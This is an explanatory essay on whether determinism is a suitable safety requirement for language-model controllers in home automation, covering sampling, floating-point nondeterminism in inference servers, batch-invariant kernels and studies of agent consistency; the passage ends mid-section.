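# Is determinism the right safety requirement for controllers built on language models?

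## What determinism and safety mean for a controller

A controller is the part of a system that chooses the commands for devices or motors. In home automation, programmers long wrote controllers as fixed rules, so that a button press or a recognised phrase triggered a preset command. Engineers now also use language models, which produce text piece by piece, so that a resident can say "it's freezing in here" and the heater comes on. These models usually pick each piece partly by chance, so the same sentence can lead to different commands on different days. Many engineers find that unacceptable in anything that opens doors or produces heat, so they ask for determinism, which means that the same request always gives the same command.

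Consider a home with a lock on the front door, an electric heater in the bedroom, and two lamps, one in the hall and one on a desk. A resident says "goodnight". Two stages come between that word and its physical effect. The first is the intent, which is that the resident wants the door locked, the lamps off and the heater low. The second is the command, such as telling the lock to close or the heater to hold 17 °C. The physical effect follows when the bolt slides and the heating element cools.

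Something can go wrong at any step between a resident's request and the device's action. The model might treat "goodnight" as a farewell to a departing guest and unlock the door, or the lock might receive the right command and jam. Determinism concerns only whether the controller gives the same command for the same input. Whether that command matches what the resident meant and whether its effects can hurt anyone are separate questions.

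### How a language model picks the next token

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the controller has written half a command and the name of a device comes next, with three serious candidates: the hall lamp with a score of 2, the desk lamp with 1 and the heater with 0. (Real device names usually take several tokens.) The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

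$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. At $T = 1$ the hall lamp gets about 67 percent, the desk lamp 24 and the heater 9. Halving the temperature raises the hall lamp to 87 percent and lowers the heater to under 2. Doubling it to $T = 2$ raises the heater to nearly 19 percent, even though nobody mentioned a heater. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Because every later score depends on the text so far, one unusual draw can change the rest of the command.

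The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws, and it gives the same text if the probabilities are also identical.

At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the most probable token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write this greedy choice as

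$$y_t = \arg\max_w \, p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the tokens already written and $\theta$ the model's fixed weights. With perfect arithmetic, greedy choice would produce the same text every time. Real servers round their numbers, and the rounding can shift with the other requests in the same batch, which is enough to flip a near tie such as 0.500 against 0.499. OpenAI exposes a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helps developers notice changes on its side, but as Joshi and colleagues report, it promises only "mostly consistent" results.

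Greedy choice is also becoming unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature from their requests. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that any non-default temperature returns an error on Opus models from 4.7 onward, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists similar restrictions for most of the company's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. A requirement for temperature zero may therefore specify a setting that the supplier no longer offers.

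### Three senses of "the same output"

Literal determinism means that the same input always gives the same text, token for token. Joshi and colleagues define a stricter version, bitwise determinism, which also requires the numbers inside the computation to be identical.

Semantic determinism allows the wording to differ as long as the action is the same. If one run lists the device before the action and another lists the action first, the lamp comes on either way. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) gives a definition that fits this case, although the paper is about software development. It uses a function $\pi$ that keeps only the properties of an output that later steps use, and treats two outputs $y$ and $y'$ as equivalent when $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$. For a home controller, $\pi$ would need to keep the device, the action, the setting and the duration.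 Without the duration, "heat for an hour" and "heat until further notice" would count as the same command.

A controller is distributionally deterministic if the frequencies of its possible responses to a request stay the same, even though individual responses are unpredictable. For example, when a user asks for "some light", the controller might choose the hall lamp 70 percent of the time and the desk lamp 30 percent, regardless of the month or the server. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility and think it often matters more than identical text.

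A literally deterministic controller also meets the other two definitions, provided that ordinary code turns its text into actions in a fixed way. Meeting either of the other two definitions does not make a controller literally deterministic. The 70/30 controller is distributionally deterministic but fails the semantic test because it lights different lamps.

Control engineers also use "deterministic" to describe timing. The software-architecture reference arc42 distinguishes temporal determinism, which means responding within a set time, from functional determinism, which concerns the outputs. A controller can respond on time and still send the wrong command to a heater.

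### What counts as input

All of these definitions begin with "the same input", and much of the disagreement about determinism comes from leaving that phrase vague. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, points out that determinism is a property of models rather than of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how its inputs and behaviour are defined. For the home, at least five things could count as the input: the request, the state of the devices, the conversation so far, the version of the language model, and other users' requests that the server is processing at the same time.

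Defining determinism as "same request, same command" rules out good controllers, because the right command also depends on the state of the room and the earlier conversation. "Make it warmer" calls for a higher target temperature when the bedroom is at 22 °C than when it is at 17 °C. A controller that set the target to 21 °C in both cases would meet the definition, but it would cool the room in the 22 °C case. Similarly, "turn it off" means nothing without the conversation before it.

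The model version matters because a provider can replace the model without changing its name. Programmers have had this problem with ordinary software too. *Determinism*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU, grades determinism by what stays fixed. The easiest grade to reach is the one where the compiler, platform and libraries all stay the same. The nearest equivalent for a language-model controller is a fixed model version on a fixed server configuration.

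Joshi and colleagues observe that if the input is taken to be the server's whole batch of requests, including those from other users, the server might be deterministic while each customer still sees varying answers. They judge determinism from the customer's point of view. That seems right for a home, because the resident can neither see nor control what strangers are asking.

Including too much in the input makes a test of determinism trivial. If the input includes the exact time, the room temperature to a hundredth of a degree and the load on the server, no input ever occurs twice, and every controller passes the test. A workable definition for the home includes the request, the conversation, the device state and the model version, but leaves out other users' requests to the server. This definition depends on a judgement about what the resident can reasonably hold fixed, and somebody has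 to write it down before a test of determinism is meaningful.

### One run or two

Safety has a different logical form. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set of all its possible runs, or traces, each of which is a sequence of states. A trace property $P$ is a set of acceptable traces. A system with trace set $T$ satisfies $P$ when all its traces are acceptable, that is, when $T \subseteq P$.

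Safety properties are trace properties that forbid some "bad thing". Any occurrence of the bad thing must show up within finite time, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "The heater's target never exceeds 24 °C" is a safety property. If the target reaches 30 °C, that run has violated the property, even if the controller lowers the target a minute later. A safety requirement for a controller is a condition of this kind that every run must meet. Anyone can judge a run against it without looking at other runs, although one acceptable run doesn't prove that the rest are acceptable.

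(A controller that never sends a command satisfies every requirement of this kind, provided doing nothing is itself harmless. Getting things done falls under what computer scientists call liveness, for example that every request eventually receives a response.)

Determinism is not a trace property, because it cannot be checked one run at a time. Suppose that "some light, please" switches on the hall lamp on Monday and, with everything else the same, the desk lamp on Tuesday. Each run is acceptable on its own, and only the two together violate determinism. More generally, if two systems each satisfy a trace property, then a system that can produce all the runs of both also satisfies it, because each of those runs was already acceptable. Determinism fails this test, since a controller that always picks the hall lamp is deterministic, and so is one that always picks the desk lamp, but a controller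 that can produce the runs of both is not.

Clarkson and Schneider use the word hyperproperty for a requirement on a whole set of runs. Their closest example is observational determinism, a security policy under which a system must look deterministic to a user without access to secrets:

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\; t[0] =_L t'[0] \Rightarrow t \approx_L t'$$

If two runs start in states that look alike to that user (the $L$ stands for "low" clearance), the runs must keep looking alike to them. A violation consists of a pair of traces, so *Hyperproperties* classes this requirement as 2-safety and ordinary safety as 1-safety.

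The difference affects how either rule can be enforced while the controller is running. A check on the heater limit needs the latest command and perhaps the current state of the device. A monitor for observational determinism has to store the runs it has already seen and compare new ones with them, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains. Even then, it can raise an alarm only when an input recurs, and the alarm doesn't show which of the two commands was wrong. A theorem of Clarkson and Schneider offers a way around the storage problem, because it turns a 2-safety requirement on one system into an ordinary safety requirement on two copies running side by side. For the home, that would mean sending each request to two copies of the controller and comparing their commands.

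Clarkson and Schneider's account also implies that an engineer can remove variation from a system without making it unsafe, because taking away possible runs never breaks a trace property. If every command that the controller might send is safe, restricting it to one of them keeps it safe. Removing variation can break secrecy, though. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if an engineer makes it always output the secret bit, it reveals the secret. Similarly, a home controller might light either the hall lamp or the desk lamp at random each evening so that nobody in the street can tell whether the house is empty. If an engineer replaces the random choice with a fixed rule, hall lamp when empty and desk lamp when occupied, the controller becomes perfectly repeatable, but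 a burglar who learns the rule can tell when the house is empty.

### Four household controllers

Since repetition and safety are different kinds of requirement, all four combinations are possible.

| | Every run is safe | Some run is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The command repeats** | "Goodnight" always locks the door and switches off both lamps | "Goodnight" always unlocks the door |
| **The command varies** | "Some light, please" switches on either the hall lamp or the desk lamp | "Goodnight" usually locks the door and occasionally unlocks it |

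Determinism is neither sufficient for safety nor logically necessary for it. A controller that always unlocks the door is deterministic in all three senses, but it is unsafe. One that alternates between two harmless lamps fails the literal and semantic tests of determinism and endangers nobody. It may annoy someone who wanted the desk lamp, but that is a failure to follow the user's intent rather than a safety failure.

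Engineers who ask for determinism are probably thinking of a door that occasionally unlocks when it should lock. Greedy choice can help there because, except in near ties, it always picks the more probable command. If the model gives "lock" 99 percent and "unlock" 1 percent, sampling will unlock the door on three or four nights a year, while greedy choice will lock it every night. But if another phrasing, such as "night then, see you", raises "unlock" to 55 percent, sampling will get it wrong about half the time and greedy choice will get it wrong every time. Determinism puts no constraint on how the responses to two differently worded requests relate to each other.

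### Why engineers ask for it anyway

The best reason to require determinism is that it makes testing easier. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016), many developers assume that they can control the inputs, that the inputs determine the outputs, and that the same test will always give the same result. Where those assumptions fail, bugs are rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce or diagnose. One run of "goodnight" in a given state is enough to test a deterministic controller on that input, but if the controller's output can vary, a pass shows only that the door stayed locked that time, and the engineer has to estimate how often it fails. Joshi and colleagues argue against determinism as a general norm, but even they want to keep it for debugging and for regression testing, where engineers rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything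 broke.

Determinism also helps investigators replay incidents. If a controller opens a door at three in the morning, an investigator would like to give it the same input and watch it open the door again. Mandl and colleagues propose a log that records the starting state, the path the run took, the results of any checks and the state the system finally accepted. They argue that an audit can rely on this log without repeating the run token by token. That seems right for establishing what happened, but the log is less helpful after a repair, when the investigator wants to know whether the fault is gone. If the controller's output varies, it may take many reruns to show that.

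Joshi and colleagues assume that each user expects identical answers to identical prompts, whatever else the server is doing. The newsletter Computer Things likewise suggests that people think of determinism as what the user experiences, one output for each input. These expectations affect safety in the house because a resident who has heard the bolt slide after "goodnight" a hundred times will stop checking the door. But the resident relies on the action, so the assistant can word its confirmation differently every night as long as the door locks.

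## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

A server's answers can vary even at temperature zero. In a September 2025 test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

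The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At token 103, where the text names the physicist's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so at that point the answers failed the literal test of determinism but not the semantic one. Most of the variety came later, since 992 answers still agreed at this point but no complete answer appeared more than 78 times. The researchers then replaced some of the server's arithmetic code, without changing the model or the prompt, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

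### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

A language model's scores come from very long sums, and the computer rounds as it adds. Many servers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 then depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them up after each of 10,000 shuffles, and got 102 different totals.

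The order of addition depends on how the server divides the work. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, and the small programs that run on it, called kernels, split each calculation to keep those cores busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two cores and rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, each core adds half of it, and the total is $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and each row's total becomes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two totals are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ.

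Servers process requests in batches because a GPU can handle many together far more efficiently than one after another, so the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. Each request adds its own rows to the batch. When another user's request arrives, the batch grows, the kernel divides the rows differently, and the scores for everyone else's next token can shift in their last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change the greedy choice.

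A kernel without this weakness is batch-invariant. Zhao and colleagues write the condition as

$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

where $X$ is a batch of $n$ requests, $X'$ is a batch of $m$ requests, and the same request stands in place $i$ of one and place $j$ of the other. The kernel $F$ must give that request the same result in both.

### Why parallel threads are mostly not the cause

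According to Thinking Machines Lab, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token normally contains no atomic adds, in which GPU cores add their results to a shared total as they finish. The unpredictable order in which the cores finish therefore doesn't normally explain why the answers vary, though engineers often say it does. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would also return exactly the same answers.

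Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from their paper as an example of this incomplete explanation. This criticism does not undermine their measurements, because they varied the batch size and the hardware.

A home controller with its own GPU, handling one request at a time, should give the same answer to the same prompt if batch size causes the variation, but its answers would still be unpredictable if thread timing were the cause. A fixed seed helps in neither case because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, seeding deals only with the randomness of sampling.

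### A near tie between two lamps

Suppose a resident asks for some light and the model has to write the name of a lamp next. To keep the sums short, suppose each lamp's score is the sum of four numbers: 12, 4, 0.04 and 0.03 for the hall lamp, and 12, 4, 0.07 and −0.05 for the desk lamp. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can hold only multiples of 0.125, so a total just above 16 rounds down to 16 if it is at most 16.0625 and up to 16.125 if it is larger.

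| Order of addition | Hall lamp | Desk lamp | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 16.07 | 16.02 | Hall lamp |
| Idle server, $(a+b)+(c+d)$ | 16.125 | 16 | Hall lamp |
| Busy server, $((a+b)+c)+d$ | 16 | 16.125 | Desk lamp |

On the busy server, the hall lamp's two small contributions arrive one at a time and each disappears in the rounding. The desk lamp's 0.07 is large enough to push the total up a step, and the −0.05 is then too small to bring it back down. The winner has about 53 percent against 47 in both cases, but it is a different lamp. (Real kernels add thousands of terms and usually keep their running totals in a finer format, so each error is smaller, but the errors pass through dozens of layers before they reach the scores.)

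Yuan and colleagues recorded one run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, and another in which "have" led "know" by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The gap in the first run corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, which is one rounding step for scores between 16 and 32.

Errors of this size cannot reverse a clear preference. If the model gives "lock" 99 percent and "unlock" 1 percent, the scores differ by about 4.6, or 37 such steps. The errors can change the output when the model is nearly undecided. Long outputs are more vulnerable because each token is another chance of a near tie, and one changed token alters the input for all later ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but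 after it most diverged again almost immediately. A controller that writes a page of reasoning before its command is therefore probably less repeatable than one that writes the command immediately.

### How often the answer changes

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve server set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The least stable was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length. On 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Each problem is worth 3.3 points on a test this short, which makes the accuracy figure look worse than it is. On the larger MATH500 set, over 90 percent of the model's answers diverged at some point,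 but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point.

With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2 percent of the MATH500 answers diverged, because the rounding errors were too small to flip most near ties. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic and keeps divergence below 3.4 percent. Answers can still diverge because the order of addition can change.

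Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, isolated the effect of load by sending 1,319 school-level maths problems to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. The comparable figure for a home controller is the 33, because a resident sees which lamp comes on but not the text behind it. Those 33 are 2.5 percent of the problems, a rate that would be high for a device that acts several times a day, but maths solutions are much longer than device commands and their answers probably change more often.

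### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes every kernel add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Operations that treat each number separately need no change, but the three that involve sums do.

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. In a large batch, each core processes whole lists, so the order of addition stays the same. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order. The easiest fix is to never split the lists and accept the idle cores.

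Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. A kernel normally cuts the result into tiles and gives each core a tile to calculate. If there are too few tiles to occupy every core, it splits the sums between cores, and for very small batches it may also use different hardware instructions that add in another order. The researchers compiled one configuration and used it for every size, which ran about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, the standard library from the GPU maker NVIDIA.

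Attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones, so its sums run over the whole text so far. While the model writes one token at a time, a kernel has to split these sums or leave much of the GPU idle. Kernels usually use as many pieces as will keep the cores busy, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

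In attention, the order of addition can also depend on how the server handles the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs only four blocks, and the order of addition changes. The repaired server writes the new tokens into the cache first, so the layout is always the same.

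The researchers timed the repair on one GPU, using the smaller model Qwen3-8B to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The open-source server vLLM took 26 seconds with its normal settings, 55 seconds with the first version of the repair, and 42 seconds with a later version that had an improved attention kernel.

### Cheaper methods from 2026

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured this on SGLang, another open-source server program. With eleven ordinary requests, SGLang generated a total of 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

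The alternative, LLM-42, makes determinism optional for each request. The server first generates a few dozen tokens by the fast method, in whatever batch is running. It then recomputes those tokens in a separate pass whose size is fixed, so the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest. It also overwrites the key-value cache with the results of the checking pass, because small differences left in the cache could affect later tokens. In the eleven-request test, this method reached 911 tokens a second.

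More than half the requests in Gond and colleagues' tests needed no correction, and the server recomputed at most 10.97 percent of tokens. Zhao and colleagues found less favourable figures on other models. The share of rejected tokens was about 18 percent on Qwen3-8B and 45 percent on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks. They suggest that a small numerical error in the second model can send a token to different sub-networks, so that the two computations really differ.

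CoRun, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant. Most kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. The server therefore processes each prompt separately, then generates all the answers in a batch of exactly 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy entries. This produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. CoRun suits a full server. With a single active request, nearly all the computation goes to dummy entries, and CoRun is slower than the batch-invariant mode if the batch has more than 64 places.

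Detent, published in November 2026, comes closest to normal speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control this switching and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. Each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang.

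Those built-in modes are what most engineers can use today, and both are off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the page lists several dozen tested models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works at temperatures above zero, where the same seed gives the same sample. An engineer who controls the server can therefore get repeatable commands without greedy choice. When SGLang introduced its mode, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

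### A hub in one home and a service in the cloud

A hub that runs its own model and handles one request at a time always has a batch of one, so other people's requests cannot affect it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested nearly this situation, sending requests one at a time at temperature zero to models running on vLLM and llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. The test used 80 tasks that each required several rounds of tool calls. With caching between requests turned off, the researchers ran every task twice in each of ten configurations, and all 800 pairs matched in every token and every reported probability.

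The result changed when the server reused cached results from earlier requests, as most servers do by default. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can skip that part the second time, but it then processes fewer tokens in one pass and may add numbers in a different order. For the model Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, turning on this reuse changed the output for 37.4 percent of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5 percent with weights compressed to four bits. The second figure is more relevant to a cheap hub, because most people fit a model into a small machine by compressing it. The differences typically appeared within the first 20 tokens of the first request that differed, so a short command offers less protection than Gond and colleagues' long matching stretches would suggest.

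The server was still deterministic in a narrower sense, because each path repeated exactly when the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each request. The cache is an input that residents can't see, but the engineer who builds the hub can control it by turning reuse off or by starting every request from the same saved state. Without reuse, each request takes longer because the hub has to reread its whole list of devices. The engineer should also check that a reset works, because the researchers found that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place. If two members of the household speak at once, the hub has to process their requests one after the other.

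With a shared cloud service, the supplier controls the batch, the cache and the kernels. The customer can send the same request at temperature zero, if the supplier still allows that setting, and get a different command because the load on the service has changed. Repeating the test at a quiet time may not reproduce the fault. Deterministic modes exist, but a supplier that turns one on for everybody slows down many chats to make a few device commands, such as those for door locks, repeatable. Turning determinism on per request, as in LLM-42, suits that mix of traffic better. A customer who needs repeatable commands and can't get such an option has to rent and configure a server or run the model in the home.

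### What a repeatable command is good for

Bitwise repeatability lets an investigator replay an incident exactly from a log of the complete input. If the replay gives a different command, the log is incomplete or part of the system has changed. Xin and colleagues add that anyone with the same set-up can check a recorded output by recomputing it.

Deterministic inference also makes regression tests easier to interpret. If an engineer rewords the controller's instructions and reruns old requests, every changed command results from the new wording, whereas on an ordinary server some of the changes would come from server load.

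Neither benefit depends on the command being right. In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text for a given problem at all three levels of load. Its accuracy was 93.63 percent each time, with the same 84 wrong answers out of 1,319. In the example of the two lamps, a batch-invariant kernel would always use the same order of addition, but that might not be the order that agrees with exact arithmetic. If it uses the other order, the desk lamp comes on every time, and repeated runs don't show how close the hall lamp came to being chosen.

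A batch-invariant server also repeats harmful outputs. If it turns "I'm cold" into a heater setting of 35 °C once, it will do so every time it receives the same input. A test engineer is more likely to catch this fault than an intermittent one if the tests include "I'm cold". Otherwise, the heater will be set to 35 °C for the first resident who says it.

### What an update does to it

The guarantee covers only a fixed set-up. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format and number of GPUs sharing the work. Detent's outputs likewise match only when the model, deployment and chosen fixed values stay the same.

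The same model can give different output on new hardware, because different GPUs use different kernels and their circuits round differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. All seven gave identical bits on all three GPUs with their method, ReproFuse, while none did with LayerCast. ReproFuse uses only arithmetic that an international standard defines exactly, in an order that depends only on the size of the problem, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the model's linear layers, which do most of the computation, so attention and some smaller steps could still differ between GPUs.

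Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler cause of changed outputs. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts today's date, so when their tests ran past midnight, the model's input changed. In one comparison, the date change alone produced different outputs for up to 37.6 percent of prompts that would otherwise have matched. A home controller often needs the date and time, so its engineer has to log them with each request and use the logged values in a replay.

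A new model version is a larger change than a new GPU. Rounding can flip only near ties, but new weights can reverse a preference of 99 to 1. Batch invariance doesn't limit how far the new model's commands may differ from the old one's, so every earlier test has to be rerun. On a deterministic server that takes one run per test, which saves a lot of testing for a hub that receives several updates a year. Replaying an old incident is harder, because the investigator needs the old weights, the old server software and a compatible GPU. A manufacturer that promises exact replay has to keep all three for as long as the promise lasts.

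## The same agent given the same task again

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a calendar search or an email sender and reading each result before choosing the next call. Agents usually run with some randomness, which adds to the variation that rounding causes even at temperature zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much this variation affects the tool calls. Six models attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to schedule a 30-minute design review with Bob at 2 pm on 2 March, and another was "What should I focus on this week?" The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so the differences between runs came from the models.

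The agents' final messages to the user matched word for word in under 5 percent of cases, but their tool calls were much more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the runs averaged 0.87 for calling the same tools in the same order, and 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments, such as a date or a search phrase. The models date from 2024 and 2025 (the newest are GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), so current agents may score differently.

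### How the two scores work

Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names, $s$ and $s'$, from two runs:

$$\text{TSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Yagubyan averages the result over all pairs of runs. Suppose a home agent switches a fan on and then sets its speed in one run, but only sets the speed in another. One insertion makes the lists equal, and the longer list has two entries, so the similarity is 0.5.

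Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step. It treats the arguments of each call as a set of name-value pairs, $f$ and $f'$, and divides the number of pairs they share by the number of different pairs in total:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{|f \cap f'|}{|f \cup f'|}$$

Suppose one run sends the bedroom heater the temperature "21" and another sends "21.0", both as text. The two calls have the same device but different temperatures, so they share one pair out of three and score 1/3. The score would also be 1/3 if the second run sent "12", because argument consistency counts the arguments that differ without measuring how the difference affects the room.

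Tool sequence similarity would be 1 in both cases, because the runs call the same tool. *SimuHome* (2025), a test suite for home agents, lists two device-control errors that show the same gap: adjusting a fan's speed without first turning it on, and operating the wrong device. The missing step lowers the similarity, but the wrong device doesn't if the device's name is an argument.

### Which differences went with failure

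Yagubyan also marked every run as correct or incorrect. A correct run had to call the required tools, give them key arguments that matched an expected pattern, and end with a response that addressed the request. Overall, 77.1 percent of runs were correct. The rate was 90.2 percent where a model's tool sequence similarity on a task was at least 0.90, and 61.2 percent where it was lower. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that varying arguments are harmless, since "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact.

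The marking scheme accounts for part of both results. A run that leaves out a required tool fails the marking and also lowers the tool score, so the two measures overlap by design. The scheme checks only the arguments that matter to the task. For example, the design review must have the right date and start time, and an email to Alice about a moved meeting must go to her address and mention 3 pm but can otherwise be worded freely. A different greeting therefore lowers argument consistency without making the run incorrect.

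The word "benign" fits email, calendar and search tasks, where many of the varying arguments are free text. In a home controller, most arguments name a device or set a number, so the word doesn't justify ignoring them.

Vague requests produced more variation. Argument consistency was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous ones. Ambiguity had a larger effect than the choice of model, and Yagubyan advises developers to clarify the task before switching models. Residents won't write specifications, but a controller can ask them what they want. In an example from *SMH-Bench* (2026), another test suite for home agents, a user remarks that the living room is a little hot, and the agent asks whether to adjust the fan or the air conditioner.

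### A score that followed the wording of a plan

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tried to make agents more repeatable by constraining them. The study tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B on calculating expected losses for 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses. The first set of constraints divided each task into four stages in a fixed order and allowed one tool per stage. Ordinary code checked each tool's output and retried failed stages a limited number of times.

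Dhage's reproducibility rate is the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common record. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Task and model | No constraints | First constraints | Constraints and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loan losses, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

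The first constraints significantly raised reproducibility in one of the four cases and lowered it in two. In the fourth, the rise from 0.91 to 0.93 could be chance. Dhage traced this pattern to a plan that the agent wrote in free text before it started. The tools, stages and outputs hardly varied between successful runs, but the record also included the plan, so "load_document" and "Load Document" counted as different behaviour. Even in the case that scored 0.38, at least 97 percent of runs completed the task correctly.

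Dhage then required the agent to write its plan as a list of stages and tools, and code checked this list before any tool ran. Three cases reached 1.000 and the fourth reached 0.980, because in two runs the model failed to call a tool. (The paper's abstract gives 1.000 for all four.)

The agents' behaviour changed less than these figures suggest. The new version also stopped recording the model's own wording and recorded the checked list instead. The four stages have a fixed order and one tool each, so only one list can pass the check, and all accepted plans are recorded identically. Most of the rise from 0.38 to 1.000 comes from this change in what is compared. With the checked plan, Gemma's runs took 41 to 47 percent longer than with no constraints, while Qwen's became faster.

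### Comparing only the properties that matter

Dhage's corrected record and Yagubyan's marking scheme both discard some differences and keep others. Mandl and colleagues make that choice explicit with the function $\pi$ in their definition of equivalence. They call $\pi$ a projection onto the properties that matter to later steps.

Repeated runs of the same task can differ in more than wording. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compares repeated assessments by the label given, the files cited and the passages cited, counting quotations that overlap in the source as the same passage. Of the 14 commercial deployments in the study, 12 changed at least one label when they received the same prompt again.

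Equivalence also leaves open whether either result is acceptable, so Mandl and colleagues add an exit check. They call the whole arrangement a deterministic envelope:

$$s^- \to B \to G \to s^+$$

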